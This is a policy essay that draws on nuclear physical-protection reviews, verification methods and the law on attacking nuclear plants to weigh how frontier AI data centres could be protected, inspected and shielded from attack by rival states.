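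The most workable arrangement might combine the rules. Members would accept protection up to SL3 without asking for reasons, because protection at that level is aimed at criminals, terrorists and insiders. An owner that wanted stronger protection would have to declare and explain its plans. Deep burial and dedicated missile defences could remain on a short list of suspect measures even if declared.

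The Fordow dispute suggests that such an agreement should, from the start, require notice when a state or company decides to build a site, rather than shortly before it opens, and that no member should be able to suspend that duty alone. The agreement should also require notice of important changes in use. Iran declared three different purposes for the Fordow plant in 20 months, and the owner of an AI site could change its use much faster.

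The owner of an SL5 site might reasonably object to answering many questions about it. Answers detailed enough to convince a rival of the site's declared purpose might also reveal where the chips are, who has access to them and which defences to attack first.

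## Can outsiders check protection without weakening it?

A government that says its AI site is merely well protected has to give rivals some way to check the claim, but a full account of the defences would also help attackers. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and regard it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements. Governments have faced the same problem with nuclear plants for decades and have mostly chosen secrecy.

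### What nuclear states tell one another

Confidentiality is one of the Amended Convention's Fundamental Principles, so a member that refuses to describe its guards is following the treaty. However, each member must send the laws and regulations that put the Convention into effect to the IAEA's Director General, who circulates them to the other members. A foreign government can therefore find out that a country requires armed guards at a plutonium store, but not how many are on duty or whether they are doing their job.

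Since 1995, the IAEA has offered reviews by foreign experts through its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The experts who prepared the Amendment decided against compulsory reviews, so a review takes place only when the host government asks for one.

### An advisory mission from request to follow-up

The IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) describe a process that usually takes nine to twelve months. It begins with a formal letter from the host government, which chooses what the team will review. The five modules cover the national rules, a particular nuclear facility, transport, other radioactive material, and computer security. The host and the agency agree on the sites to visit.

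The IAEA proposes a leader and a team of experts from other countries, and the host can reject any of them. Three or four months before the mission, the leader visits to settle the schedule. The host later sends the team, in English, its laws, a description of its regulator and some public information about the sites.

The mission normally lasts ten working days. The experts read documents, interview regulators and plant staff, and watch how people work, which may include an exercise or an inspection by the national regulator. They meet every day to compare notes. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when the US Department of Energy hosted a mission, nine people spent 11 days on it. They reviewed the national system and visited one facility, a small reactor site at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico.

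Before leaving, the team gives the host a draft report with three kinds of finding. Recommendations are based on the Convention or the IAEA's main security texts, suggestions are ideas for improvement, and good practices are examples other countries might copy. The host has four weeks to comment. The IAEA then gives the host the final report, keeps one copy under tight restrictions, and shows the report to nobody else without the host's permission. The experts must return or destroy any sensitive information they collected.

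The host decides whether to act on the findings. It can ask the IAEA for help with training, new laws or better equipment, and the agency recommends inviting a team back within three to five years to see what has changed.

This procedure protects secrets well, but it does not establish whether the guards would stop an attack, which is what a worried neighbour would most like to know. The IAEA says that a mission is not an inspection or an audit. The team may not see the design basis threat, the time each barrier would delay an attacker, or the time guards need to respond. Without those figures, nobody can calculate whether the guards would succeed. Often, the experts can confirm only that a plant has a sensible way of testing itself.

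The lessons from these missions circulate more widely than the reports. To mark the hundredth mission, the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)* listed 100 good practices with the identifying details removed. They range from major measures, such as keeping government inspectors permanently at power reactors, to small ones, such as one facility's playing cards printed with 52 pieces of safety and security advice for staff. Plant managers can learn from the list, but it doesn't reveal which plants it describes.

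### Who has invited the reviewers

The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996 and the hundredth to Zambia in 2023, an average of fewer than four a year. By then, 60 countries had hosted at least one. Safeguards inspectors, who check whether states have diverted nuclear material, made nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

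Follow-up missions are uncommon, making up only 22 of the 96 missions in one IAEA count. Most hosts have had much less scrutiny than Finland, which hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022 and has used the latest findings in rewriting its nuclear law.

Many countries with large nuclear industries have hosted a mission, including Japan, Canada, Germany and Sweden. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and China have hosted one, but Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes invited reviews could calm rivals, because India and Pakistan are the obvious pair to reassure each other.

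A country that has hosted a mission may have shown the experts very little. The host helps choose the sites, and Sandia's small reactor facility, for example, does not hold the most worrying US material. *International Nuclear Security Peer Reviews* (Nilsson, Bernhard and Jorant, 2019) calls for making these reviews general and putting them on a sustainable footing. That would help, since an invitation would no longer be unusual, but it would not by itself let one country see what the experts found in another. A host can choose to share the findings, as Canada did when it published a version of the report on its 2015 mission.

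### Public scores and supplier visits

NTI's Nuclear Security Index, first published in 2012, scores countries on public evidence, such as the treaties they have joined, the laws they have passed, how much weapons-usable material they hold and whether they invite peer reviews. Because it doesn't require a country's invitation, it can include North Korea, which is unlikely to host an IPPAS team soon. NTI (2025) uses the 2023 edition to argue that government attention to nuclear security is declining by almost every measure, particularly in countries that hold weapons-usable material.

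The NTI Nuclear Security Index is useful for embarrassing governments that have no law against nuclear sabotage, but it is a poor measure of how well guards perform because NTI does not inspect facilities. Excellent regulations could earn a country a high score even if its guards are careless, and secrecy could lower the score of a country whose guards are excellent.

Suppliers of nuclear material have more leverage. The United States has sent teams since the 1970s to check how other countries protect the nuclear material it sold them. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the teams had made 55 visits between 1994 and 2010 and found that sites met the IAEA's recommendations only about half the time. The auditors also complained that the supply agreements gave American officials no specific right of access, so the visits depended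 on the buyer's cooperation.

Half of these visits revealed shortcomings, even though they were arranged and the countries were friendly enough to buy American nuclear material. That is probably the best evidence that checking in person is worthwhile. It also suggests that laws and treaty memberships, which are most of what other governments can see, are an unreliable guide to how well sites are physically protected.

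Countries that export AI chips could ask for something similar. In 2024 the US Commerce Department created a programme that let approved foreign data centres receive advanced chips more easily if they met security and reporting conditions, which could include on-site reviews by American officials. The buyer gets no right to inspect American sites in return. This one-way arrangement might work for a data centre in the Gulf, but it would not reassure China about a laboratory in California.

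### Doel 4 and Y-12

On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium opened a valve and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The turbine overheated, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. No radiation escaped. Because the damage was to the non-nuclear part of the plant, the incident probably would not count as sabotage under the Convention's narrow definition.

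The culprit almost certainly had permission to be there, so fences and gate searches were of little use. Foreign experts with ten working days could not have identified one disloyal employee either, but they might have noticed that a person could reach an important valve alone and unwatched. Reviewers are good at finding that kind of weakness. The IAEA's *News* page records a review of Belgium's nuclear security in December 2014, four months after the incident at Doel.

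The other failure was at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences and painted slogans on the storage building. The Energy Department's inspector general found broken cameras and guards who had grown used to false alarms, even though the site had a large budget, strict rules and plenty of official oversight. Foreign reviewers would not have been there to notice the broken cameras, because the plant is military.

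Two cases can't show how good nuclear security is in general. They also come from countries where such failures become public, and a break-in at a secretive state's plant might never be reported. But both happened in rich countries with established regulators, and a foreign government could not have predicted either failure from reading that country's rules.

### Looking inside an AI site

An outsider might want to check how well the owner of a frontier AI site protects it and, separately, what the owner is doing there.

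For the first, an IPPAS-style mission would transfer fairly easily, though nobody seems to have worked out the details. Foreign experts could confirm that a company vets its staff, tests its defences against SL3 attackers and fixes what the tests reveal, without learning the results. The confidentiality rules would need to be tighter than the nuclear ones, because someone who learns of a flaw in an AI company's network may be able to exploit it remotely the same day, while exploiting a gap in a reactor's fence still requires taking a team to the site.

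Nearly all the published work is about the second question, which is also the one rivals care about more. The three most detailed studies are by Harack and colleagues; Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025); and Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). They cover many of the same methods.

| Method | What it would check | What it might expose | The researchers' estimate |
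|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay on site | Layout and size of the site | Possible at once (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Whether staff know of violations | Whatever the staff reveal | Little preparation needed, effectiveness unclear (Baker and colleagues) |
| Secure devices fitted to existing chips | Whether a chip is doing its declared work | Little, if nobody tampers with the device | One version designed and tested in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) |
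| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips matches the declared work | Models and data, if the tap leaks | Probably possible to evade until much more research is done (Baker and colleagues) |
| Verification hardware plus a mutually trusted data centre | Whether the computing obeys agreed rules | Little in principle | Not feasible today, feasible after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

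The methods that are ready first are mostly intrusive. Scher and Thiergart point out that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more access. That is true, but a government afraid of spies or missiles will be especially reluctant to do so. The less intrusive methods need years of funded work, and the time estimates assume that serious effort has begun. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study still describes chip security as too weak to stop a well-resourced attacker from faking a chip's location.

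Watching the entrances is the least intrusive method available now, and it has a good precedent. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile but had no right to move freely around the factories.

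A joint team could watch a data centre's doors in much the same way. A cluster of 100,000 chips fills about 12,500 ordinary eight-chip servers, each weighing over 100 kg, so moving many of them in or out would be hard to hide. The team would not see the work inside, and it would miss a stolen model, which could be carried out on a small drive or sent over a network. After a few months at the gate, the inspectors would also know the guards' shifts, which could weaken the site's security if that information leaked.

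### Checking the work without reading it

An inspector can learn what the chips are doing by treating computing time a bit like nuclear material and asking the owner to account for it. The owner logs every job. Sensors on the power supply help estimate how much work the chips did in total, and network taps can reveal traffic that doesn't match the log. The inspector then re-runs a sample of the logged jobs to check whether they produce the recorded results.

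An inspector can check a long log of jobs by re-running a small random sample. If 5 percent of the jobs are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. This assumes that re-running a false job exposes it, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem because a cheat could design code and data to pass the test.

The totals need to be more accurate, because an error that would be acceptable in most kinds of bookkeeping could hide the training of a near-frontier model. A site with 100,000 chips can perform about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the owner accounts for 90 percent of them, the missing tenth is about 10²⁵ operations, more than twice what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model of 2025.

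Scher and Thiergart also like a simpler method, which limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. The chips in a group of 128 might have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the building. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model produces for its users, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need to see any code. The method is weaker against an owner who uses a finished model for secret research, since that may look like serving customers.

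This equipment creates another security problem. A network tap sits in the middle of the cluster, where a spy would most want access, and a rival has helped approve it. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet such devices extensively and restrict what they can do. One sensible restriction would be to limit the information they send out of the building. A device that can send only one pass or fail each day releases 365 bits in a year, while a model's weights run to terabytes. A site under SL5, which has no connection to outside networks, might be able to accept that if a person carried the result out by hand. But both sides would have to be sure that the device had no hidden transmitter and that its result was accurate.

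The inspector also needs somewhere to re-run the jobs. The owner won't send its models to the rival's computers, and the rival won't trust results from the owner's computers. The proposed solution is a mutually trusted data centre, whose hardware and software both sides have examined. It would release the result of the check but not the model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even though they assume algorithms improve quickly and developers can spread training across many small sites. They think a few years of intense work could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable at scale, but they expect only limited checks on AI in weapons even after five years of effort.

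### An auditor who answers to one country

American AI companies are about to get some outside scrutiny, though it was not designed with foreign governments in mind. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each promised to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor checking its models by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post). The companies are also to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

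The commitments add deadlines to an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the accord's launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord is not binding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalties for missed deadlines.

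The audits examine how models behave, not physical security such as guards and locks. The new controls are partly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. China has some interest in that because those systems could be Chinese, but the announced commitments do not include showing other governments the results.

If a US company sent Chinese officials a clean report, they would know that the company had hired the auditor and that the US director of national intelligence chairs the task force overseeing the accord. If the US government were using the company's data centre for a secret breakout, it might well be able to order the auditor to keep quiet. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese auditor's report on a Chinese laboratory. A national auditor is more believable when it reports a failure, because nobody expects a company to pay an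 auditor to invent one.

Domestic audits could still make a later international check easier, because they would leave records, common definitions and people who know the sites. Foreign inspectors could then test a sample of the auditors' work, much as IAEA inspectors start from a plant operator's own accounting records.

Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint inspection agency in 1991. Its Brazilian inspectors check Argentine plants and its Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones, so neither country has to rely on the other to audit itself. A similar arrangement between the United States and China for AI would be harder to set up, because the inspectors would work close to model weights and research secrets that their own governments would want, and each side would assume that some of the other's inspectors were spies.

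One way to reduce that danger would be to split the choices an IPPAS host largely controls between the two sides. The country under inspection could reject any inspector it distrusted or insist on inspectors from a third country. The other side would choose which declared buildings and records the inspectors sampled. A host that controlled both choices could pick friendly experts and show them its best-run site.

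## Does an accepted norm stop states from attacking?

Guards at nuclear plants prepare for thieves and saboteurs, and the Amended Convention leaves what armies do in wartime to other law. An AI treaty on the same model would probably do the same, so a government could meet every duty to protect its AI sites and still face the risk that a rival would bomb them. Separate rules cover attacks on nuclear plants, but they have gaps, and several of the states most likely to attack never accepted them.

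### The law on attacking nuclear plants

The main rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release floodwater or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. An attacker who could cut the power lines instead would have trouble claiming the exception.

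In *Prohibition of military attacks on nuclear facilities*, Carlson (2022) criticizes the exception as hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which says that civilians keep all their other legal protection. He also thinks the article covers too few facilities, since a large research reactor, a reprocessing plant or a store of used fuel could also release a lot of radiation. The negotiators first meant power stations only as an example, but they could not agree on a longer list. The rule also does not cover enrichment plants such as Fordow.

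The Protocol has 174 parties, but the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it without ratifying it, and Israel and India never joined. NPEC, an American non-profit that studies nuclear proliferation, notes that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual describes power stations as generally important enough to count as military objectives.

Article 56 bears on the difference between protection and hardening. It says governments should try to keep military objectives away from a nuclear power station, but lets them put troops and weapons there to defend it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), these forces may act only to repel attacks on the plant, with weapons limited to that purpose. As long as they comply, the enemy may not attack them either. The law of war therefore already accepts an air-defence battery as legitimate protection for one kind of civilian site. The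 same rule would not reassure a state that feared an AI breakout, because a battery at an AI facility would keep the project running even if it could only shoot down incoming missiles.

The IAEA's General Conference, where all member states have a vote, has adopted broader wording than Article 56. In 2009 it declared that any armed attack or threat against nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" violates the UN Charter, international law and the agency's statute. The declaration covers plants of every type, including unfinished ones, but an attacker can claim that it doesn't apply because the plant is for weapons.

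Diplomats noticed this problem in the 1980s, when the Conference on Disarmament discussed a treaty against attacking nuclear facilities. One suggestion was to protect only plants under IAEA safeguards, so that inspectors, rather than the attacker, would decide whether a plant was peaceful, but nobody took the idea further. Even the general declaration may be losing support. In September 2025 Iran withdrew a draft General Conference resolution against attacks on safeguarded nuclear sites after the United States lobbied against it.

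### The list that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan, neither of which is bound by Article 56, made each other a much broader promise in an agreement signed on 31 December 1988. Each agreed not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's nuclear installations. The text, reprinted in the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time*, covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and any other site with nuclear fuel or material. It has no exception for plants that serve a weapons programme. Every 1 January each country sends the other the latitude and longitude of its sites.

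India and Pakistan reached the agreement because they feared attack. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor at Osirak in 1981 made Pakistan worry about its nuclear plants. In 1984, Pakistan reportedly received intelligence that India and Israel were planning to strike its enrichment site at Kahuta. India worried about the F-16s Pakistan had bought from the United States. Each country had nuclear sites it could not fully defend, and each could strike the other's.

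India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every year since 1992, including 1999, when they fought a war over Kargil. The 35th exchange was in January 2026, eight months after four days of air and missile strikes on each other, according to *India, Pak exchange list of nuke sites*. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*, a study that uses declassified documents and interviews, finds that both countries have consistently complied with the agreement in peace and in conflict.

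It is harder to say how much of this the agreement caused. Each country already had reasons not to bomb the other's reactors, since wind and rivers could carry the contamination back to its own people and the other could retaliate in kind. The Stanley Center paper considers the conditions that brought the two sides together more important than the text. The lists are unverified, and each side reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first one. Both governments already wanted to avoid such an attack, and the agreement seems to have helped mainly by giving them a yearly occasion to confirm their promise.

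### From Osirak to the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said it acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make bombs, and that it struck then to avoid spreading radiation. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA said its safeguards there had worked satisfactorily. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the safeguards system. But it imposed no sanctions, and Israel ignored the Council's call to open Israeli nuclear plants to inspectors.

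In 2007 Israel destroyed a second reactor, al-Kibar in Syria. North Korea had supplied it, and Syria had built it in secret. Few governments protested this time, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor. Safeguards seem to have strongly affected how other governments judged the two attacks, but they did not affect whether Israel attacked.

Carlson's list of earlier attacks also includes Iraq's air strikes on Iran's unfinished power reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s and the American bombing of Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre in 1991. None of the attacking states on the list was a party to Additional Protocol I at the time, and none hit a working power station. Article 56 of the protocol therefore had little chance to restrain attacks until 2022.

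That year Russia, which is a party, attacked Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe. Russian troops took it on 4 March after a short battle with its Ukrainian guards. Guards at nuclear plants are not there to stop an army. IAEA inspectors had been satisfied with Ukraine's nuclear programme, so Russia could not plausibly have been trying to stop Ukraine from building a bomb. It said it was protecting the plant, but it also moved military equipment and supplies onto the site.

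Two days before the seizure, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, set out seven "indispensable pillars" of nuclear safety and security in the war, including intact buildings, staff free from undue pressure and a secure power supply from the grid. In May 2023 he presented five principles specifically for Zaporizhzhia to the Security Council. Nobody should attack the plant or attack from it, base heavy weapons there, endanger its outside power supply or essential equipment, or do anything that would undermine these principles.

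These principles have no penalties, and Russia still holds the plant. Shelling has repeatedly cut its power lines, which is dangerous because a reactor needs cooling for months after it shuts down. But neither army has set out to destroy the reactors, and IAEA staff have lived at the site since September 2022. Self-interest would explain much of that restraint, since Russia wants to keep the plant and Ukraine wants it back.

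The June 2025 attacks on Iran are the strongest counterexample to the idea that inspections protect a site. Israel began bombing on 13 June, saying that Iran was close to having a nuclear weapon. Nine days later, American bombers hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, all declared sites that inspectors had been visiting. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. The day before the first strikes, the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said afterwards that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

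Inspections may even have helped the attackers. Anyone could learn from the agency's reports how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, and the board's vote supported the argument that diplomacy had failed. A secret programme would have revealed less, though it would have raised its own suspicions.

Israel and the United States did not attack Iran's one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, that June. It was the only major Iranian nuclear site that Article 56 would have covered, but neither attacker had accepted the article. Both also had another good reason to avoid the plant, because countries across the Gulf take their drinking water from the sea beside it. The norm against attacking nuclear plants seems much stronger where an attack could spread radiation than where it could only stop a programme.

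The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and preventing an Iranian bomb was again one of Washington's stated aims. Inspectors had still not been able to return to the bombed plants. In July President Trump threatened Pickaxe Mountain, which inspectors have never entered. Within about a year, an inspected plant had been bombed and an uninspected one threatened.

### Drones over the Gulf

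On 1 March 2026, the day after the new war began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started fires. A drone strike nearby damaged a third Amazon centre, in Bahrain. Russia had fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centres in 2022, but the Gulf strikes were the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial ones, according to *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

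The damage caused banking and food-delivery apps to fail in the Emirates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in September Amazon gave up trying to recover data that customers had stored only at two of the damaged sites. Most customers had already used backups to resume operations elsewhere.

American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, according to Moffet and Travers's *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). Iran later threatened a range of American companies' sites, including Stargate UAE, a giant AI campus under development in Abu Dhabi. In October Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centres, AI facilities and cables in the region if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to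 attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). On 30 November he said such attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century", according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026).

Russia and Ukraine have since attacked each other's data centres. In September Russia bombed a Ukrainian data centre that it said military intelligence was using. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Morales, 2026) reports that the strikes cut off 100,000 households. On 6 October Russia said it had hit four more to disrupt military logistics and the control of troops, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). That week Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and Russians had trouble sending email and making payments. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data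 centres* (2026) cites a conservative count of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October.

None of these attackers said it was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance, and Russia is years behind the leaders in AI anyway. The attacks are poor evidence of what China or the United States would do about a rival's most advanced project in peacetime. They are much better evidence that no taboo protects data centres in war. OBrien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, expects states to treat data centres as legitimate strategic targets from now on and to attack them even in conflicts short of war.

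### When a data centre is a lawful target

No treaty gives data centres the special protection that Article 56 gives power stations, so the ordinary law of war applies. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* works through it in detail. Iran, Israel and the United States are outside the Protocol, but the main steps bind them as customary law:

1. The attacker asks whether the building makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, present use or intended future use. A company's contract with an army is not enough, because the building itself has to serve the army. This threshold is fairly low.
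2. The attacker asks whether damaging the building would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A speculative advantage does not count. If the army has backups elsewhere there may still be a definite advantage, but it will be small.
3. If real doubt remains, the attacker must treat the building as civilian.
4. Even if the building is a military objective, the attacker must call off the strike if it expects the harm to civilians and civilian property to be excessive compared with the military advantage.
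5. The attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm, for example by using a cyberattack if one would achieve the same result.

Iran's stated reason fails at the third step because an attacker has to identify a target's military role before striking it. Iranian state television said the strikes were meant "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. There is no public evidence that any army was using the Amazon sites. American rules generally keep the Pentagon's cloud data inside the United States or on the Pentagon's own bases, though another country's forces might have been using the sites.

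Rezaei's threat has a different flaw. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* summarises the legal scholar Michael Schmitt's view that economic, financial and psychological gains are not military advantages. Schmitt also holds that an attacker must judge each site by itself, so a list of hostile companies does not replace evidence about particular buildings. The United States has long taken a broader view and treats some economic targets that fund an enemy's war, such as oil, as legitimate. Because it has the most data centres of any country, others could use that broader view to justify attacking its own facilities.

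Suppose an AI company owns five buildings in a country at war:

| What the building does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Runs the army's targeting software | Military objective |
| Stands empty, but the army will move its software in next month | Military objective, because of its intended use |
| Trained the army's model last year and now serves only shops | Civilian |
| Stores staff records for park rangers | Civilian |
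| Trains a new commercial model that the army has no plans to use | Probably civilian |

A rival that feared a breakout would care most about the last building, and the test gives it little basis for attacking that one. It could argue that any sufficiently powerful model will end up in military hands, but that argument is close to the speculation the rules exclude.

All of this applies only once an armed conflict exists. In peacetime the rival would first have to justify using force, which the UN Charter allows only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Like Israel in 1981, it would argue that it had to act before a danger became unstoppable. The Council rejected that argument when the target was a reactor under inspection. A government might make it more persuasively about an AI project that nobody could inspect. If the attacker were China or the United States, it could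 also veto any resolution condemning the attack.

### One building with many tenants

Most large data centres rent computing to many customers, and an army may be one of them. Lawyers generally agree that military use can make the whole building a military objective, but they disagree about what duties an attacker has to the other customers.

Suppose an army uses five of a data centre's 100 halls, and hospitals, banks and shops use the rest. The United States and Israel would regard the whole building as a single military objective, so the attacker need not weigh the loss of the other 95 halls. The view the ICRC has championed would require the attacker to weigh that loss against the advantage of disabling the five, and to spare the civilian halls if it can. Under either view, the attacker must take into account harm to people in or near the building. It must also take into account the patients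 who would die if a hospital lost its records, as long as it could have expected those deaths.

The second view would rule out many more strikes, particularly since a fire that starts in the army's halls is likely to spread. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* would assess the structure, the servers and the data separately. Moffet and Travers conclude that attacks on data centres are generally unlawful because a bomb cannot hit only one customer's servers. That seems right for most shared commercial sites but too broad as a general rule, because a centre that worked only for an army would be an ordinary military target.

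The law gives an AI company one clear reason to be careful about its customers. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) warns that putting military data and models on a shared commercial cloud makes civilian infrastructure a more plausible target. A developer that serves an army from the same data centers as its other customers may be taking away those customers' best protection from attack.

### When the law gives a reason to harden

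A defending government must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks. Under the Protocol, this includes trying to keep military objectives out of densely populated areas. Much of this has to be done before a war. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) argues that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how well to protect them may determine the risk to civilians when fighting starts.

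Moffet and Travers think the duty requires states to physically separate civilian data centres from those an army uses, much as they should not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions mean strict separation or extra measures to secure a shared site, and whether the host state, the military customer or the company should provide them.

Either reading gives a government a lawful motive for some hardening. Thicker walls, fire barriers, air defence and spare capacity in another region would all reduce the harm to civilians from an attack on a data centre that supports hospitals and water plants. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) want governments to prioritise spreading data centres out geographically. Hendrycks and colleagues would see many of the same measures as making a project harder to stop.

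The duty does not justify every protective measure, because it exists to protect civilians, not the owner's work. It is a strong reason to reinforce the roof of a site that serves millions of people, but a much weaker reason to reinforce a remote cluster that only trains new models, since few civilians would suffer directly if that cluster stopped. A rival would also worry more about the training cluster. A government that cited the duty to justify putting one under a mountain should therefore expect to be asked which civilians this would protect.

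In practice the two uses are often hard to separate. At least two of the Yandex sites that Ukraine hit provided everyday cloud services and also housed AI supercomputers. An owner could move some hospital records into a training site and then claim a duty to harden it. An agreement on AI sites could discourage this by calling for owners to put essential civilian services elsewhere before fortifying a site. This would be consistent with the law, which generally favours keeping military work away from civilians, and with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build large data centres far from cities.

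### A non-attack pledge for AI sites

For a government that fears an attack on its AI sites, the agreement between India and Pakistan is a closer precedent than the Amended Convention because it applies directly to armies. It also does not depend on judging what a site is for, since each country agreed not to attack the other's nuclear plants even though it knew or strongly suspected that some of them served a weapons programme. Mazarr's proposal that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects is similar, though it would not necessarily include a yearly list of sites.

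The circumstances are less encouraging, because an attacker that destroys a data centre does not have to fear fallout drifting home. Fear of retaliation might deter attackers instead, since the attacker and its target would both have huge investments in AI, but in 2026 the Gulf and Ukrainian strikes led to more strikes. Those countries were already at war, though, and two powers at peace would have more to lose by attacking first.

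A larger difference is that India could expect to survive Pakistan getting the bomb. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it permanently powerless would have much less reason to keep a promise not to attack as the rival got close to building it. The states that struck Osirak and Fordow said they could not wait.

Supporters of MAIM would object to the pledge even if both sides kept it. The India-Pakistan wording covers any action aimed at causing damage, so an AI version would forbid covert sabotage and destructive cyberattacks as well as missile strikes. A leading state could then race towards dominance while its rival's promise protected it from attack. Negotiators might add an exception for projects that threatened a breakout, but each government would decide for itself when the exception applied. The "peaceful purposes" condition in the IAEA declaration has the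 same weakness, because an attacker can get around it by claiming that the facility isn't peaceful.

The yearly list of sites that India and Pakistan exchange may be the easiest part of their agreement to copy for AI. Their agreement bars attacks on every nuclear site, listed or not. An AI pledge could instead protect only listed sites, which would give owners a reason to declare new ones early. But if the agreement collapsed, each side would still have the coordinates of the other's AI sites. A government worried about this would be most likely to leave off the small, scattered sites that depend on concealment.
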